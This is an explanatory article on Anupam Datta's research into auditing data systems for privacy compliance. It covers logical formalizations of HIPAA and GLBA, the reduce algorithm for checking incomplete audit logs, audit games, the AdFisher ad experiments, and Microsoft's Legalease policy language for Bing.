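# Anupam Datta's research on auditing data systems for privacy compliance

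## Why Datta's privacy research centers on auditing

Anupam Datta, a computer scientist, studied how to detect when an organization breaks a privacy law or its own privacy promises. He led this research program as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and called it "privacy through accountability". Its main tool is the audit, in which a person or software looks for past violations in an audit log, a record of who sent, read or used which data and when. Datta and his collaborators expressed two US privacy laws as logical formulas and designed an algorithm that checks logs against such formulas. With Microsoft Research, they also built a system that checked whether the Bing search engine handled personal data according to its privacy policy.

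Datta earned his doctorate at Stanford, where the work began. In January 2007, *Economist on Contextual Integrity* (Zimmer, 2007) described him as one of three Stanford computer scientists trying to turn a philosophical theory of privacy into something a program could use. He has since left Carnegie Mellon, and an undated author biography, *Anupam Datta*, lists him as co-founder, president and chief scientist of TruEra.

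Datta's research starts from the difficulty of checking whether organizations follow privacy rules. US law sets these rules for some industries and leaves others largely to write their own. The HIPAA Privacy Rule governs how health-care organizations may use and disclose patient information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) sets similar rules for financial institutions. Web companies such as Google and Facebook publish privacy policies and promise to follow them. In *Privacy through Accountability*, an overview of the research, Datta (2014) pointed out that whoever checks compliance often cannot see inside the people or programs that handle the data.

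Datta gave two examples. In the first, doctors, nurses and administrative staff in a hospital have a legitimate right to open patient records, and some may abuse it. The hospital can see in its audit log that a nurse opened a file, but not why. In the second, a web user or advocacy group wants to know whether Google uses race to choose advertisements. The group can feed Google's system different information and watch which ads come back, but it cannot read the code.

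In slides for a talk, also titled *Privacy through Accountability*, Datta distinguished external oversight, where the auditor can only probe a system from outside, from internal oversight, where a company's own auditor may have access to the source code. The Bing system is an example of internal oversight. It combined Legalease, a language for writing privacy policies, with Grok, an inventory of which programs and files held which personal data.

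### Why access control falls short

Computer security has traditionally relied on prevention. Access control software decides whether to release a record at the moment someone requests it. Datta argues for auditing on the grounds that privacy rules often depend on facts that nobody can establish at that moment. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, which he wrote with Blocki and colleagues, illustrates this with clauses from HIPAA.

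Some clauses require actions in the future. A hospital must normally let patients opt out of its directory, but if this is impracticable, for instance because a patient is in a coma, it may wait and offer the choice once that becomes practicable. When the hospital gives out the directory entry, no software can tell whether it will later offer the patient that choice.

Other clauses depend on purpose. A hospital may disclose a record for treatment, but it might be unlawful for the same doctor to send the same file to the same recipient for another purpose. Still others depend on belief. A hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused it. Without that condition, the clause would let hospitals give the police health information about anyone who had died.

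These cases are common. In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (2010), DeYoung, Garg and colleagues examined the parts of both laws that deal with sending information and found that virtually all the HIPAA clauses and half the GLBA clauses involve purposes or beliefs. All but one of the clauses also require someone to classify a message's contents, for example as psychotherapy notes, a task the researchers left to human judgment.

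DeYoung and colleagues proposed that access control should assume the undecidable conditions hold, allow the request, and leave those conditions to a later audit. They rejected having a person approve each doubtful request in hospitals, because a doctor facing an emergency cannot wait for approval. An audit finds a wrongful disclosure only after it has happened. Datta accepted this drawback and counted on detection, blame and punishment to discourage further wrongful disclosures.

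Datta credited the general idea of auditing to earlier work. Butler Lampson argued in 2004 that logs recording the relevant evidence can be used to detect violations, establish accountability and punish violators. Daniel Weitzner and colleagues argued in 2008 that preventive access control alone cannot protect privacy in an open information environment. Datta thought theory was missing. Researchers had studied the principles of access control extensively but the principles of audit comparatively little.

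DeYoung and colleagues estimated that an organization could enforce 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses they studied with no audit effort per disclosure, in part by settling questions in advance. For example, if a hospital's information desk can see only directory information and answers only directory requests, the purpose of its disclosures is fixed by design. Another 30 clauses would need a little effort from a trained non-expert, and the remaining 37 would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. These figures are the researchers' judgments about each clause, not measurements of auditors at work, but they suggest that automation would reduce the human work without eliminating it.

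### From a theory of privacy to a logic

A program needs a precise definition of a privacy violation before it can look for one. Datta took his from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is a right to appropriate flows of personal information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on its social context, because health care, education, friendship and employment each have their own norms. Nissenbaum (2007) noted that the philosophers James Rachels and Ferdinand Schoeman had recognized this idea in various ways, and that professions such as law and medicine had long built it into their confidentiality rules.

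A norm in this theory has five parameters:

- the role of the sender
- the role of the recipient
- the role of the subject, the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes

Transmission principles include confidentiality, which bars the recipient from passing the information on; consent; and notice, which requires that the subject learn that the information has been transmitted. A patient telling a doctor about symptoms fits the norms of health care. If the doctor repeats them to someone not involved in the treatment, the type of information and the subject are the same, but the flow breaks the norm. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* describes the test as identifying the context, describing the flow, finding the norms that apply, and checking whether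 the flow conforms to them.

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth et al., 2006), which Datta wrote with Nissenbaum and others, turned part of this theory into a formal logic. The model contains agents who hold roles and send each other messages about people. A history of the system is a trace, a sequence that alternates between states (who holds which role and knows what) and actions (Alice sends her test results to Bob, her doctor). A privacy policy is a formula that is true of some traces and false of others. The researchers wrote these formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "at some time in the past" and "at every time in the future" to ordinary logic, so a policy can require a patient's consent before a disclosure or a notice after it. Using temporal logic also turned several questions about compliance into problems that logicians already knew how to solve mechanically.

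The logic sorts norms into two kinds. A positive norm gives permission: a hospital *may* disclose a record if the purpose is treatment. A negative norm sets a requirement: a hospital may disclose psychotherapy notes *only if* the patient has authorized it. A transmission is lawful when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. In symbols, with φ⁺ for positive norms and φ⁻ for negative ones, the condition for p₁ to send message m to p₂ is

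maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The policy as a whole is the statement that, at all times, whenever p₁ sends m to p₂, maysend(p₁, p₂, m) is true. It follows that a single unsatisfied negative norm blocks a transmission, however many positive norms permit it.

This early work formalized only five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA, as a proof of concept. It was an open question whether the approach would work for a whole statute. DeYoung and colleagues formalized all the parts of both laws that concern the transmission of information, 84 clauses in HIPAA and 15 in GLBA. They needed a richer logic, PrivacyLFP, that could also express purposes, deadlines in real time and clauses that refer to themselves. With the legal text and explanations, the formalization took up about 120 pages. They left out sections that impose abstract duties,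 such as developing standards for the security of customer records, because these do not describe any particular transmission.

Written as formulas, the two laws differ in how they treat disclosures they don't mention. HIPAA's 84 clauses divide into 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions, so the rule in effect forbids any disclosure that it does not list as permitted. GLBA has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no explicit positive norms, so it permits any disclosure that it does not forbid.

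GLBA also has a clause that refers to the law's own definition of a lawful disclosure. An outside company that receives customer information from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. In the logic, maysend therefore appears in its own definition, and the equation can have more than one solution. The researchers chose the greatest solution, which allows the most transmissions, reasoning that a formalization should not forbid anything the law allows.

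When DeYoung and colleagues wrote this clause out, they found what they considered a loophole. Suppose a bank sends information to company A, which lawfully sends it to company B, and B now wants to send it to company C. The clause restricts only companies that received the information from a financial institution. B received it from A, so the clause does not apply to B, and the protection ends after two transfers. DeYoung and colleagues proposed covering any information that *originated* at a financial institution, and they wrote the formula for this repair. They also could not determine from HIPAA's text whether a public health authority that receives hospital records for controlling a disease must use them only for that purpose or may use them for any other lawful one.

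The exercise gave some support to contextual integrity as a description of the law. On a rival view, which the researchers attribute to Alan Westin, privacy is a person's control over information about them. HIPAA does not fully fit that view, because it lets hospitals disclose records for treatment or disease control without the patient's consent. Under these clauses, whether a disclosure is allowed depends on whether it serves the goals of health care.

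PrivacyLFP was better suited to stating the law than to checking compliance with it. In 2011 Datta, Deepak Garg and Limin Jia restricted the logic so that an algorithm called reduce could check a policy against an incomplete audit log.

### Purposes, punishments and experiments from outside

Purpose is one of the conditions that an ordinary log does not settle, and Datta worked on it separately with Michael Tschantz and Jeannette Wing. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) and a 2012 paper, they defined an action as being for a purpose when it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. They modeled planning with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical way to describe how an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Their algorithm compares the logged actions with what an agent pursuing only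 the allowed purpose would plan to do, and reports a potential violation where the two differ. The main result is a formal definition of purpose, which Datta described as the first for such policies, together with a way to automate part of the audit. The method requires a model of how the work is properly done, so someone must supply a model of treatment before it can be used to audit a hospital.

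Auditors also have limited time, and the people they audit can adapt. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between, for example, a hospital and an employee. The hospital can inspect one of n record accesses, so it chooses a probability of inspecting each, along with a punishment level between 0 and 1. Harsh punishment also hurts the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive. The employee knows the hospital's strategy and commits whichever violation then benefits them most. The hospital's best strategy is hard to find because the employee's expected loss is the chance of inspection multiplied by the punishment, which rules out the usual efficient optimization methods. The paper's algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the user likes, in time that grows only polynomially with n. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*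 (2014), extends the model to several inspectors with restricted reach, such as managers who audit only their own direct reports.

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) presents AdFisher, a tool for studying Google's ads from the outside by running randomized experiments with simulated users. (The first author is Amit Datta, also at Carnegie Mellon.) Simulated users have no gender, so the researchers used the gender setting on Google's Ad Settings page as a stand-in. In May 2014 they ran 1,000 fresh browsers in 100 blocks of ten, randomly set half to female and half to male, sent them all to the same 100 employment websites, and collected the ads Google served them on the *Times of India* site. A classifier trained on 900 of the browsers guessed the gender setting of the other 100 from their ads with 93% accuracy, where chance would give about 50%.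 The difference in ads between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.00005 after correction for multiple tests). The ads that most strongly indicated the gender setting came from a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+", which Google showed 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

This is strong evidence that the gender setting changed the ads in that experiment, but weaker evidence of a lasting pattern. The result rested mainly on two ads from one advertiser. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, those ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to the male group, but the overall difference was no longer statistically significant. Datta and colleagues did not claim that anyone had broken a law or policy, and they could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them had produced the difference.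 They wrote that assigning blame would require access that only the companies had.

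## Checking an incomplete audit log against a privacy law

By 2011 hospitals could buy software, such as FairWarning, that searched their audit logs and flagged suspicious entries. It did not help an auditor decide which flagged entries recorded violations of the law. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm, `reduce`, designed to make this decision wherever the log contains enough evidence.

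The output of reduce is a residual policy, a formula containing only what remains to be checked. When the hospital has more information, it runs reduce again on the residual policy and the fuller log. The process ends when the formula becomes "true" (no violation) or "false" (a violation), or when a person has settled whatever is left.

### Four kinds of gap

The algorithm works on atoms, the smallest statements in a formal policy that can be true or false. "Bob sent message M to Alice at time 11" is an objective atom, because a program can decide it from the log. Whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious is a subjective atom, because it needs human judgment. Garg and colleagues describe four ways in which a log can fail to settle an atom:

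- Subjective: the log contains no answers to questions of judgment or belief.
- Future: the policy depends on something that has not happened yet, such as a reply due next week.
- Spatial: the information is somewhere else. A hospital may keep its log of messages at one site and its list of who is whose doctor at another.
- Past: the log may be missing whole moments. An auditor cannot confirm that a condition has always held if there were times for which no record exists.

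They model an incomplete log as a partial structure, which marks every atom true, false or unknown. The kind of gap determines which atoms are unknown. With a future gap, they are all the atoms dated after the last entry. With the spatial gap above, they are all the atoms about roles. With a past gap, they are the atoms stating that a time missing from the log occurred within a given interval. Since all four kinds of gap make atoms unknown, reduce can treat them alike. Earlier methods for checking policies over time assumed that the log held everything relevant up to the present.

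Logs also grow. A partial structure L′ extends L, written L′ ≥ L, if every atom that L marks true or false has the same value in L′. Atoms that are unknown in L can become true or false in L′.

### How reduce works

For a policy built only from atoms, "and" and "or", Reduce replaces each true atom with ⊤ (true) and each false atom with ⊥ (false), and leaves unknown atoms in place. Simplification then removes the parts that are settled. For example, "⊤ and P" becomes P, and "⊥ and P" becomes ⊥.

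The difficulty comes from quantifiers, such as the phrase "for all senders, recipients and messages" that begins many HIPAA clauses. A message can contain any text, so there are infinitely many possible messages, and a program that tried them one by one would never finish. But a hospital has sent only finitely many messages, and only those can break a rule about sending.

Garg and colleagues therefore allow only restricted quantifiers, written ∀x.(c ⊃ φ), which means that φ must hold for every x that meets the condition c. The condition may not contain subjective atoms. Reduce processes such a formula in four steps:

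1. It searches the log for every x that meets c. Call these cases t₁ to tₙ.
2. It writes out φ once for each case and reduces each copy.
3. It joins the results with "and".
4. It adds a remainder clause, which applies the original rule to any further x that meets c.

In symbols,

reduce(L, ∀x.(c ⊃ φ)) = ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ ∧ ∀x.((c ∧ x ∉ {t₁, …, tₙ}) ⊃ φ)

where ψᵢ is the result of reducing φ with tᵢ in place of x. The remainder clause is necessary because a later log may contain new cases. It excludes the old ones so that the next run does not check them again. For "there exists", reduce joins the cases with "or" instead, since one satisfactory case is enough.

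This works only if the search in step 1 finds finitely many cases. To guarantee that, Garg and colleagues used mode analysis, a technique from logic programming. For each kind of atom, the policy's designer states which parts a program can compute from which others. For example, a program can read the people and types of data from a message's tags, but it cannot list every possible message about a person. The log supplies every message sent, along with its sender and recipient.

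The mode check uses these declarations to test whether each quantified variable has a source for its values. The condition "p₁ sends m to p₂, and m has a tag for q's data of type t" passes because the log supplies m, and m supplies q and t. If the second half referred to a different message, m′, the condition would fail because nothing would supply m′. The check examines only the policy, so one check before the audit is enough, and it takes time proportional to the policy's length.

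An earlier system by David Basin and colleagues (2010) used a stricter test, in which every variable must appear in some atom that has finitely many cases by itself. A message's purpose label fails that test because a program can find the label only once it has the message. The mode check is looser, so it accepts realistic policies that the stricter test rejects.

Garg and colleagues proved three properties of reduce:

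- Termination: if φ passes the mode check, reduce(L, φ) finishes for every L, and its output passes the mode check too.
- Correctness: if reduce(L, φ) = ψ, then for every L′ ≥ L, L′ ⊨ φ if and only if L′ ⊨ ψ. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", and the same equivalence holds for "makes false".
- Minimality: an atom appears in ψ only if it appears in φ and L marks it unknown.

Correctness means that an auditor can discard the original policy after a run and continue with the residual policy. Minimality means that nobody has to determine by hand what the log already shows. For minimality, the atoms of a quantified formula are only those in the cases found so far, so a remainder clause with no cases yet adds no atoms.

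### Alice requests her record

The technical report follows one request through two runs. Under the policy, when a person requests information from their record, someone in the records department must send it at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days.

At the first run the log covers times 1, 3 and 7, and its only event is Alice's request for her medical record at time 3. Reduce finds this one case and returns

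D ∧ R

where D is the duty to send Alice her record by time 33, and no later than was feasible, and R is the original rule applied to all other requests. Nobody has replied yet, so D stays whole.

By the second run the log also covers time 11, when Bob, who works in the records department, sends Alice a message M. R is unchanged, because there are no new requests. D becomes more specific, and the residual policy is now

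((contains(M, Alice's record) ∧ ¬feasible(3) ∧ ¬feasible(7) ∧ E) ∨ F) ∧ R

where ¬ means "not". E covers any other time between 3 and 11 that may later turn up in the log: replying must have been infeasible then too. F allows for a different reply that meets the conditions by time 33.

Reduce has established that Bob had the right role and that he sent Alice a message before the deadline. A human auditor must still judge whether M contained Alice's medical record, whether replying was infeasible at time 3, and whether it was infeasible at time 7. If the auditor finds that M contained the wrong record, the hospital may not have broken the rule yet, because F allows another reply before time 33.

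In another example, the log can prove a violation. The policy lets one party send a patient's health information to another only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. At time 7, A sends B a message about C's medications. B is not C's doctor, and the log contains no consent from C. If the auditor knows that the log is complete up to the time of the audit, the formula simplifies to "false", which means A broke the rule. If the log may have past gaps, C may have consented at a time it does not cover, so the auditor can't tell whether A broke the rule.

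Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result for rules that forbid something from ever happening and that contain no subjective atoms. If the log is complete up to the present, the next run of reduce after a violation will detect it.

Reduce can also be used to check a disclosure before it happens. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta and colleagues suggest adding the planned action to a copy of the log and running reduce on that copy. The result is that the action complies, does not comply, or complies if the listed conditions hold. A doctor could check those conditions before sending a file.

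### How much of HIPAA a program could check

Despite its restrictions on quantifiers, the logic can directly express 81 of the 84 HIPAA clauses in the 2010 formalization. The other three have quantifiers whose conditions need human judgment. Everything under those quantifiers is subjective as well, so Garg and colleagues treat each whole quantified formula as a single subjective atom and leave it for a person to judge. They also dropped the operators for self-reference, so the 2011 algorithm does not cover GLBA's self-referring clause.

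Subjective atoms are the larger obstacle. Of the 881 atoms in the formalized clauses, 578 are subjective, and only one clause has none. Without further effort, a program could settle about a third of the atoms. Garg and colleagues estimate that simple measures, such as standard message formats, could mechanize 402 of the 578 subjective atoms, leaving 176. A program could then settle 80% of all the atoms, distributed as follows.

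| Share of a clause's atoms that a program could settle | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

Five of the six clauses in the last row consist of a single subjective atom, so a person would have one question to answer.

These figures are based on counts of atoms in the text of the law, not hospital data. A clause that a hospital applies every day has the same weight as one it never uses, and Garg and colleagues note that they could not correct for this without real logs. The average also depends heavily on a few long clauses, since five of the 84 contain 197 of the 402 atoms that could be mechanized. The estimate of what could be mechanized comes from the 2010 formalization, so the count of 17 fully automatic clauses is not independent confirmation of that study's figure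 of 17 clauses needing no audit effort.

Even when an auditor must still make a judgment, the reduce algorithm saves some work by finding the relevant cases and filling in the names, messages and times. An earlier HIPAA checker by Lam and colleagues (2009) avoided such judgments by assuming that every stated purpose and belief was correct. It covered three sections of the rule and could not express future obligations.

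A hospital may still have more open questions than its auditors can answer. Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm, Regret Minimizing Audits, which recommends how many accesses of each type to inspect, such as accesses to celebrities' records and to other patients' records. After each audit cycle, it gives more weight to the allocations that produced smaller losses. Its regret is the average extra loss per cycle compared with the best fixed allocation in hindsight. With N possible allocations and T cycles, regret is at most about 2√(2 ln N / T), which approaches zero as T grows. The bound holds even if employees know the method and adapt to it. Auditors must still decide each case they inspect.

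*Automating Audit with Policy Inference* (2021) presents a later method for reducing the number of judgments. It infers general access rules from a log and has a person validate them. For a broad class of policies based on attributes of the data and the people involved, the inferred rules eventually cover the full policy, after which no manual audit is necessary. In a case study with synthetic medical records and HIPAA, the rules converged quickly. Because the records were synthetic, the study cannot show whether real judgments about feasibility or suspicion follow such regular patterns.

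### Implementation and speed

The technical report contains proofs but no working system. The conference paper that followed, Garg, Jia and Datta's *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports an implementation, which the researchers ran on simulated audit logs to check compliance with HIPAA. The implementation is available for download from Garg's publication list, *Research Papers*.

The algorithm spends most of its computation searching the log for cases. Database indexes speed this up by making it possible to find entries by recipient, for example, without reading the whole log. The implementation uses two indexing heuristics, both guided by the structure of the policy formula. The researchers concluded that the algorithm was fast enough for practical use. In theory, its running time grows polynomially with log size, and its memory use grows polynomially with policy size. The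 tests on simulated logs measured speed, not how many violations the algorithm would find in a hospital or how long staff would need to work through the residual policies.

Reduce is slower than it needs to be on some policies because it searches a stored log by brute force. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) presents an alternative called précis, which reads events as they happen and keeps summaries of the information it will need later to check the policy. Where a summary could be infinite, précis uses brute force instead. In tests on synthetic logs against a baseline very similar to reduce, it achieved speedups of up to 2.5 to 6.5 times for HIPAA policies and up to 1.5 times for GLBA policies. Précis is not always faster, because building a summary takes time even if the summary is never used.

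Précis is also less general than reduce. It requires every atom in the log to be marked true or false, never "unknown", and every future obligation to have a fixed deadline. HIPAA's duty to offer the directory opt-out once it becomes practicable to do so has no such deadline.

### Missing, mislabeled and contradictory entries

Reduce's guarantees concern the formula and the log, but an auditor cares about what happened in the hospital. Suppose a nurse reads out a patient's details over the phone and no system records the call. Reduce finds no case to check and returns only the general remainder clause. That output is correct, because the clause still applies if the call comes to light, but it gives the auditor no reason to look for the call. The same thing happens if the log records a message but lacks the tags naming the patient and the type of data. Reduce's usefulness in a hospital depends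 heavily on what the hospital's record system logs. In *Correct Audit Logging*, Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016) instead specified what a program must log and defined a log as correct if it meets the specification.

Wrong labels are a different problem because they can produce a wrong verdict. Garg and colleagues assume that senders label each message with a purpose and tag it with the people and data types it concerns, and they acknowledge that the tags may not match the contents. Standard message formats would let a program check more atoms, but the audit would then rely more on what senders write. An employee could pass the program's check with a false label that a human reader might have caught.

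The model cannot represent contradictory logs. A partial structure gives each atom one value, so if one system records that Alice consented and another records that she did not, someone must choose between the records or mark the atom unknown before running reduce. If a later correction changes an atom from true to false, it breaks the requirement that each log extend the last. The correctness theorem then no longer covers the residual policy, so the auditor would have to start again from the original policy.

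Gaps between sites are easier to handle, at least in theory, because merging two consistent logs only turns unknown atoms into known ones. But institutions may not want to share their logs. *Privacy-Preserving Audit for Broker-Based Health Information Exchange* (Oh, Chun and colleagues, 2014) addressed auditing in networks through which institutions share patient records.

An organization that stores its logs with a cloud provider may also want to hide them from that provider. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues, 2015) presents two encryption schemes that hide most of the data but reveal enough to run many database queries. It also adapts the reduce algorithm to run on logs encrypted this way.

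## Legalease, a language for privacy policies

The reduce algorithm checks records of who sent what to whom. For Bing, Microsoft instead needed to check what programs did with personal data, and several thousand developers were constantly changing those programs. In the 2014 paper *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, Sen, Guha, Datta and colleagues described how people did this checking by hand and how Legalease let privacy staff write rules that a computer could check.

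### Compliance by meeting

Lawyers wrote the privacy policy in general terms, because it had to satisfy laws worldwide and products changed quickly. Privacy champions, employees in the product groups, worked out what the policy required of each product and told the developers. The developers wrote the code, and a compliance team audited them from time to time.

The paper illustrates the process with the promise that "full IP address will not be used for advertising". In a meeting, a privacy champion learns that an advertising auction uses IP addresses to estimate people's locations, which affects the bids. The champion suggests dropping the last of the four numbers in each address, which makes the estimate only slightly worse. The developers change the code, and auditors later ask them whether the change is still in place. Then the team that detects advertising abuse needs the full address,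 so the policy may need an exception with its own conditions. A single step could take weeks because someone had to find the right people and get them into several meetings.

Datta said part of the problem was that lawyers and developers "don't speak the same language", according to the Carnegie Mellon University press release *Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft Research Automate Privacy Compliance for Big Data Systems* (2014). Bing had deployed Grok the year before, but writing policies for it was cumbersome. Legalease grew out of an internship that Shayak Sen, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student, did at Microsoft Research India.

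Sen and colleagues had three goals for the language:

- Usability: people with no training in logic should be able to write it. Each clause should match a sentence of the English policy, because different teams own different parts of the policy and need to update their own.
- Expressiveness: it should be able to state the real policies of a company like Microsoft, and adapt as those policies change.
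- Compositional reasoning: the result for a whole policy should follow from the results for its parts, so that a new exception affects only the clause that contains it.

### Clauses and exceptions

A Legalease policy is one ALLOW or DENY clause, which may have exceptions. Each exception is a clause of the opposite type and can have its own exceptions, to any depth. Sen and colleagues took this structure from the logical formalization of HIPAA and GLBA, where rules with exceptions are common.

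The promise about IP addresses takes three steps to write. `DENY DataType IPAddress` forbids all use of IP addresses. The exception `ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated` then permits shortened ones. Finally, a purpose limits the ban to advertising:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The exception does not need to repeat the purpose because it applies only within the DENY clause. Uses other than advertising remain unrestricted, as in the English sentence.

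`DataType` and `UseForPurpose` are attributes. The Bing system used four of them:

| Attribute | What it describes | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| DataType | The kind of data | IPAddress, SearchQuery |
| UseForPurpose | What the data is for | Advertising, AbuseDetect, Sharing |
| InStore | Where the data is stored | AdsData, AdClickLogs |
| AccessByRole | Who uses the data | AbuseTeam, Intern |

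If a clause omits an attribute, it covers every value of that attribute. Replacing `UseForPurpose Advertising` with `InStore AdsData` in the clause above turns a rule about using full IP addresses into a rule about storing them. Sen and colleagues wanted this kind of edit to be easy because many companies' policies restricted storage and access, but restrictions on use protect people more meaningfully.

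The values of each attribute form a concept lattice, an ordered set of categories in which any two have a smallest category that contains both and a largest category that both contain. IPAddress, for example, lies below both UniqueID and Location, so a rule about location data also covers IP addresses. The top category, ⊤, includes everything, and the bottom category, ⊥, includes nothing. Two categories overlap if the largest category they both contain is not ⊥.

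The lattice for DataType also records some of the data's history. Each value pairs a type with a typestate, a tag for what has happened to the data, such as `:Truncated`, `:Encrypted` or `:Expired`. Privacy champions rank the typestates by sensitivity. One value lies at or below another if both its type and its typestate do:

t:s ≤ t′:s′ if and only if t ≤ t′ and s ≤ s′

Truncation makes an IP address less sensitive, so IPAddress:Truncated lies below IPAddress. A ban on IP addresses therefore covers truncated ones too, unless the policy makes an exception for them.

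### How the rules work

The checker evaluates the policy at each node of a data flow graph. The nodes are data stores, programs and people, and the arrows show data passing between them. Grok labels each node with its values for the four attributes.

An ALLOW clause applies to a node if it covers everything in the node's label. If the clause applies, it allows the node unless one of its exceptions denies the node. If the clause does not apply, it denies the node.

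A DENY clause applies if every item it lists overlaps the node's label. It then denies the node, unless one of its exceptions allows the overlapping part. If the clause does not apply, it allows the node.

Let T_G be the node's label and T_C the values in the clause. ALLOW applies when T_G ⊑ T_C, meaning that every value in the label lies at or below some value in the clause. DENY applies when ⊥ ∉ T_G ⊓ T_C. The overlap T_G ⊓ T_C contains, for each value in the clause, whatever part of it the label shares, so a ⊥ in the overlap means that the label has nothing in common with one of those values.

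Because every listed item must overlap the label, a DENY clause can forbid a combination while permitting its parts. Sen and colleagues demonstrate this with a policy that allows everything except using IP addresses together with account IDs:

```
ALLOW DataType ⊤
EXCEPT
     DENY DataType IPAddress, AccountID
```

The ALLOW clause covers any label, so the result depends on its exception, the DENY clause. For a node with only IPAddress, the overlap is {IPAddress, ⊥}, so the DENY clause does not apply and the policy allows the node. For a node with both types, the overlap is {IPAddress, AccountID}, so the DENY clause applies. It has no exceptions of its own, so the policy denies the node.

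The checker compares exceptions to a DENY clause only with the part of a program's label that overlaps the clause. Suppose an advertising program uses truncated IP addresses and search queries. The ban on full IP addresses should not stop it, but the exception `ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated` does not cover search queries. If the checker compared that exception with the whole label, it would deny the program. Using only the overlap leaves the search queries out of the comparison.

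Sen and colleagues proved three properties of these rules:

- Totality: every policy either allows or denies every possible label.
- Unicity: no policy both allows and denies the same label.
- Monotonicity: if someone weakens a policy, for example by broadening an ALLOW clause or removing one of its exceptions, the new policy allows everything that the old one did.

Unicity means the language needs no separate method for breaking ties. In one of the paper's examples, a policy denies access to IP addresses, makes an exception for the abuse detection team, and then excludes interns from that exception. Dave, an employee, falls under both the team clause and the intern clause. The more deeply nested clause applies, so he has no access.

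### A ban that appears to have no effect

The paper also encodes a longer version of the IP address policy, in which Microsoft may use IP addresses to detect abuse but may not combine them with account information when it does. The encoding adds a second exception to the DENY clause for advertising:

```
ALLOW DataType IPAddress
      UseForPurpose AbuseDetect
EXCEPT
      DENY DataType IPAddress, AccountInfo
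```

Sen and colleagues do not work through this policy for a particular node. Applying their printed rules by hand suggests that the ban on combining the data never takes effect.

The English policy forbids an abuse detection program from reading IP addresses together with account information, but the Legalease version allows it whether or not abuse detection overlaps with advertising in the purpose lattice. If the two purposes do not overlap, the outer DENY clause does not apply. If they do overlap, the outer clause applies, but its exceptions are checked only against the part of the program's data use that the clause covers, which includes IPAddress but not AccountInfo. The ALLOW clause for abuse detection covers that part, and the ban inside it does not apply because it requires both types of data. This assumes that IPAddress and AccountInfo do not overlap, as the paper's own example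 assumes for IPAddress and AccountID.

`ALLOW DataType IPAddress` covers only labels whose data consists entirely of IP addresses, so an exception within it for labels that also contain account information can never apply. Sen and colleagues point out that the lattices allow automatic checks for policy exceptions that have no effect, and such a check should catch this one.

The ban would work if it were directly under an outermost ALLOW clause, where the checker compares it with the whole label. The published encoding of Bing's policy puts all its bans on combinations there, so this problem does not affect them. But the example shows that a policy can closely resemble its English source and still mean something different.

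### Testing the language on privacy champions

To find out whether the intended users could write Legalease, Sen and colleagues ran an online survey at Microsoft. They recruited 12 unpaid volunteers through a company mailing list. Most were privacy champions, whose time in the job ranged from two weeks to more than six years. The volunteers rated their coding experience at 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 5 (expert).

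Participants' only training was a single page of definitions, examples and lattice values, on which they spent an average of 2.4 minutes. They then took an average of 14.3 minutes to encode nine clauses from Bing's privacy policy, choosing from a list of lattice values supplied with each question. Their answers scored an average of 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, and a majority of participants encoded each clause correctly. They rated the difficulty as neutral, at 3.17 on a scale where 5 was very easy.

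These results are encouraging for such brief training, but the sample was small, self-selected and drawn from one company. The survey also tested no other language, so it cannot show that Legalease is easier than the alternatives. Sen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested policy languages without an authoring tool, which made a direct comparison difficult.

The tasks were also fairly simple. Only one of the nine clauses in the published answers needs an exception of its own, so the survey hardly tested nesting, the feature most likely to cause mistakes. Participants did not have to build a lattice either.

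People outside Microsoft had more trouble with a later variant of Legalease. In *PRIVGUARD* (2022), Wang, Khan and colleagues tested it on 30 volunteers from Twitter and WeChat, who received no training. The seven who had never programmed got 38% of the questions about understanding policies wrong, and 31% of those about choosing the right encoding. The 15 who knew at least two programming languages got 16% and 17% wrong. The variant included technical privacy methods that all groups found hard, so the survey doesn't directly test the original language. Wang and colleagues advised people without programming experience to accept a ready-made policy.

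### Encoding Bing's and Google's promises

Sen and colleagues encoded every part of Bing's and Google's October 2013 public privacy policies that concerned how the companies' internal systems stored and used data. Both encodings begin with an unconditional ALLOW, followed by DENY clauses as exceptions, so like GLBA they permit whatever they do not forbid.

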